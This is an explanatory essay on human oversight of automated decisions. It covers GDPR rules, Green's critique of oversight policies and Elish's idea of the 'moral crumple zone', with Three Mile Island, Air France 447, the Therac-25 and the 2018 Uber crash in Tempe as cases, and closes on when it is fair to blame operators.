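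In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that most uses of AI involve a person somewhere and so fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The SCHUFA ruling narrows this gap, and people can ask for their personal data whether a person or a machine made the decision. But if an employee gives a credit score only moderate weight, the applicant may still learn little about how the score affected the result.

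### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches depend on abilities that people have not shown.

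The second part of the argument is that this mistaken assumption does harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. Suppose a benefits office buys software that wrongly suspects people with irregular incomes of fraud. If the software cut benefits by itself, the office would face pressure to fix or abandon it. But if a caseworker has to approve every cut, the office can present that approval as a safeguard. When someone wrongly loses their benefits, the office can also blame the caseworker instead of the supplier or the managers who bought the software.

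The experiments described earlier strongly support the first part, since people often accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations. The second part is plausible but harder to establish, because nobody knows how many of these algorithms governments would have rejected had they been unable to promise human oversight.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The benefits office, for example, might plant errors in old files and publish how many its caseworkers caught. The public would then review the agency's justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it won approval.

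This goes further than Article 14, which lets an organisation equip people to oversee a system without first showing that they succeed. It would also be slow and expensive, and officials would go on deciding without the algorithm in the meantime. If they make more mistakes than caseworkers using the software would, the delay also does harm. An agency should therefore test its current procedure on the same files.

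### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Green discusses reasons besides accuracy to want a person involved: due process, dignity and justice for the individual. Wilson and colleagues cite the philosopher Linda Eggert, who treats compliance, dignity and responsibility as separate problems in human control of weapons.

One reason laws require a human is contestability, which is people's ability to challenge decisions about them. When the GDPR allows an automated decision because it is necessary for a contract or the person has consented, that person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Suppose software rejects a tenant because it confused her with a former occupant who left unpaid bills. She can clear this up quickly if someone is willing to listen and able to change the decision.

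A challenge like this can also make decisions more accurate. Disputed decisions are probably wrong more often than others, and the tenant provides information the software didn't have. A routine reviewer who sees only the software's data has neither advantage. But the option to challenge a decision does little for people who don't know about it or don't have time to use it.

Dignity is a different concern. SCHUFA predicts a person's behaviour from the behaviour of people with similar characteristics. An applicant may reasonably want someone to consider their own circumstances, even if the prediction is more accurate on average. Other applicants may prefer software to an official who they fear is prejudiced against them.

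Accountability means someone can give reasons for a decision and answer for its consequences. This does not require a person to approve every case. The head of the benefits office could answer for the software's results, and would have more power than a caseworker to correct a recurring fault.

These are good reasons for genuine review even where it doesn't reduce errors, but they don't justify token review. An official who approves each refusal in five seconds hears no objections and considers nobody's circumstances. The reasons are therefore a better reply to someone who wants to abolish human review than to Green, who objects that governments rely on it without evidence.

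### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, and that this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which had started automatically. Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. But the operators had to infer the water level from a misleading indirect reading, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble.

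Elish also notes that news reports on the crash of Air France flight 447 focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the airspeed probes, which Airbus already knew could ice up. Under US certification rules, Elish adds, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If a crash then results from how the pilot and autopilot interact, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

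Flight 447 fits the idea less well than Three Mile Island does. The pilots could still control the aircraft, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to react. Their actions can be a real cause of the crash without being the only one.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When technicians entered certain commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation while its display indicated that it had not. Reports blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated.

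A few well-known accidents can't show how often operators get too much of the blame. However, the law can give companies a reason to put someone in a role where this could happen. Wilson and colleagues say that a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role. That exclusion would have given companies an incentive to describe a system as having a "human in the loop", however little that person did.

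### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee, called a safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over if needed. Soon afterwards, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found failures by both. According to Elish's summary of the board's preliminary report, the software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's original automatic braking while its own software was driving.

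According to the board's final report of November 2019, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited a second before responding, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms.

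The driver had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little to prevent complacency. Uber had cameras in its cars but rarely checked the recordings, and a few months before the crash it had cut the staff in each car from two people to one.

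Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The company had settled with the woman's family. In 2020, a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The case only partly fits Elish's idea. The driver had working brakes and a clear instruction to watch the road, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Choosing to look at a phone is also different from losing concentration after hours of uneventful driving. But Uber decided how the software would react and how closely to supervise its drivers, and only the driver got a criminal conviction. Even if she deserved some blame, the law may have divided it badly.

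### When it is fair to hold the operator responsible

Holding an operator responsible is easiest to justify if they knew of the danger, or would have known with reasonable care, and had the time and power to prevent it. The cases differ on these points:

| Operator | Knowledge | Time | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Knew of a fault, but instruments misled them | Hours | Could run the pumps, but had limited authority |
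| Flight 447 copilots | Knew the speeds were unreliable, but did not recognise the stall | About four minutes | Had working flight controls |
| Therac-25 technicians | The display hid the overdose | Little use without knowledge | Little use without knowledge |
| Tempe safety driver | Would probably have seen the woman if watching | Probably a few seconds if watching | Had brakes and a steering wheel |

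People who have the power to override a system also need permission to use it. A bank employee may have a button that overrides a credit score, but if the bank reprimands anyone who presses it, the employee has little real power. The employer also controls how much time reviewers get, and it is unfair to blame a reviewer with 30 seconds per case for missing an error that takes ten minutes to find.

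Knowing how other careful people do in the same position also helps in assigning blame. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. If a developer does the same at work, an employer who knew of that result has little excuse for having relied on the developer's approval. A common mistake can still be careless, but replacing the developer would probably not prevent the next one.

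An employer that intends to hold its reviewers responsible should therefore record what each of them could see, how long they had, and what happened to those who refused. Without these records, an investigator may be able to find out only who gave approval.
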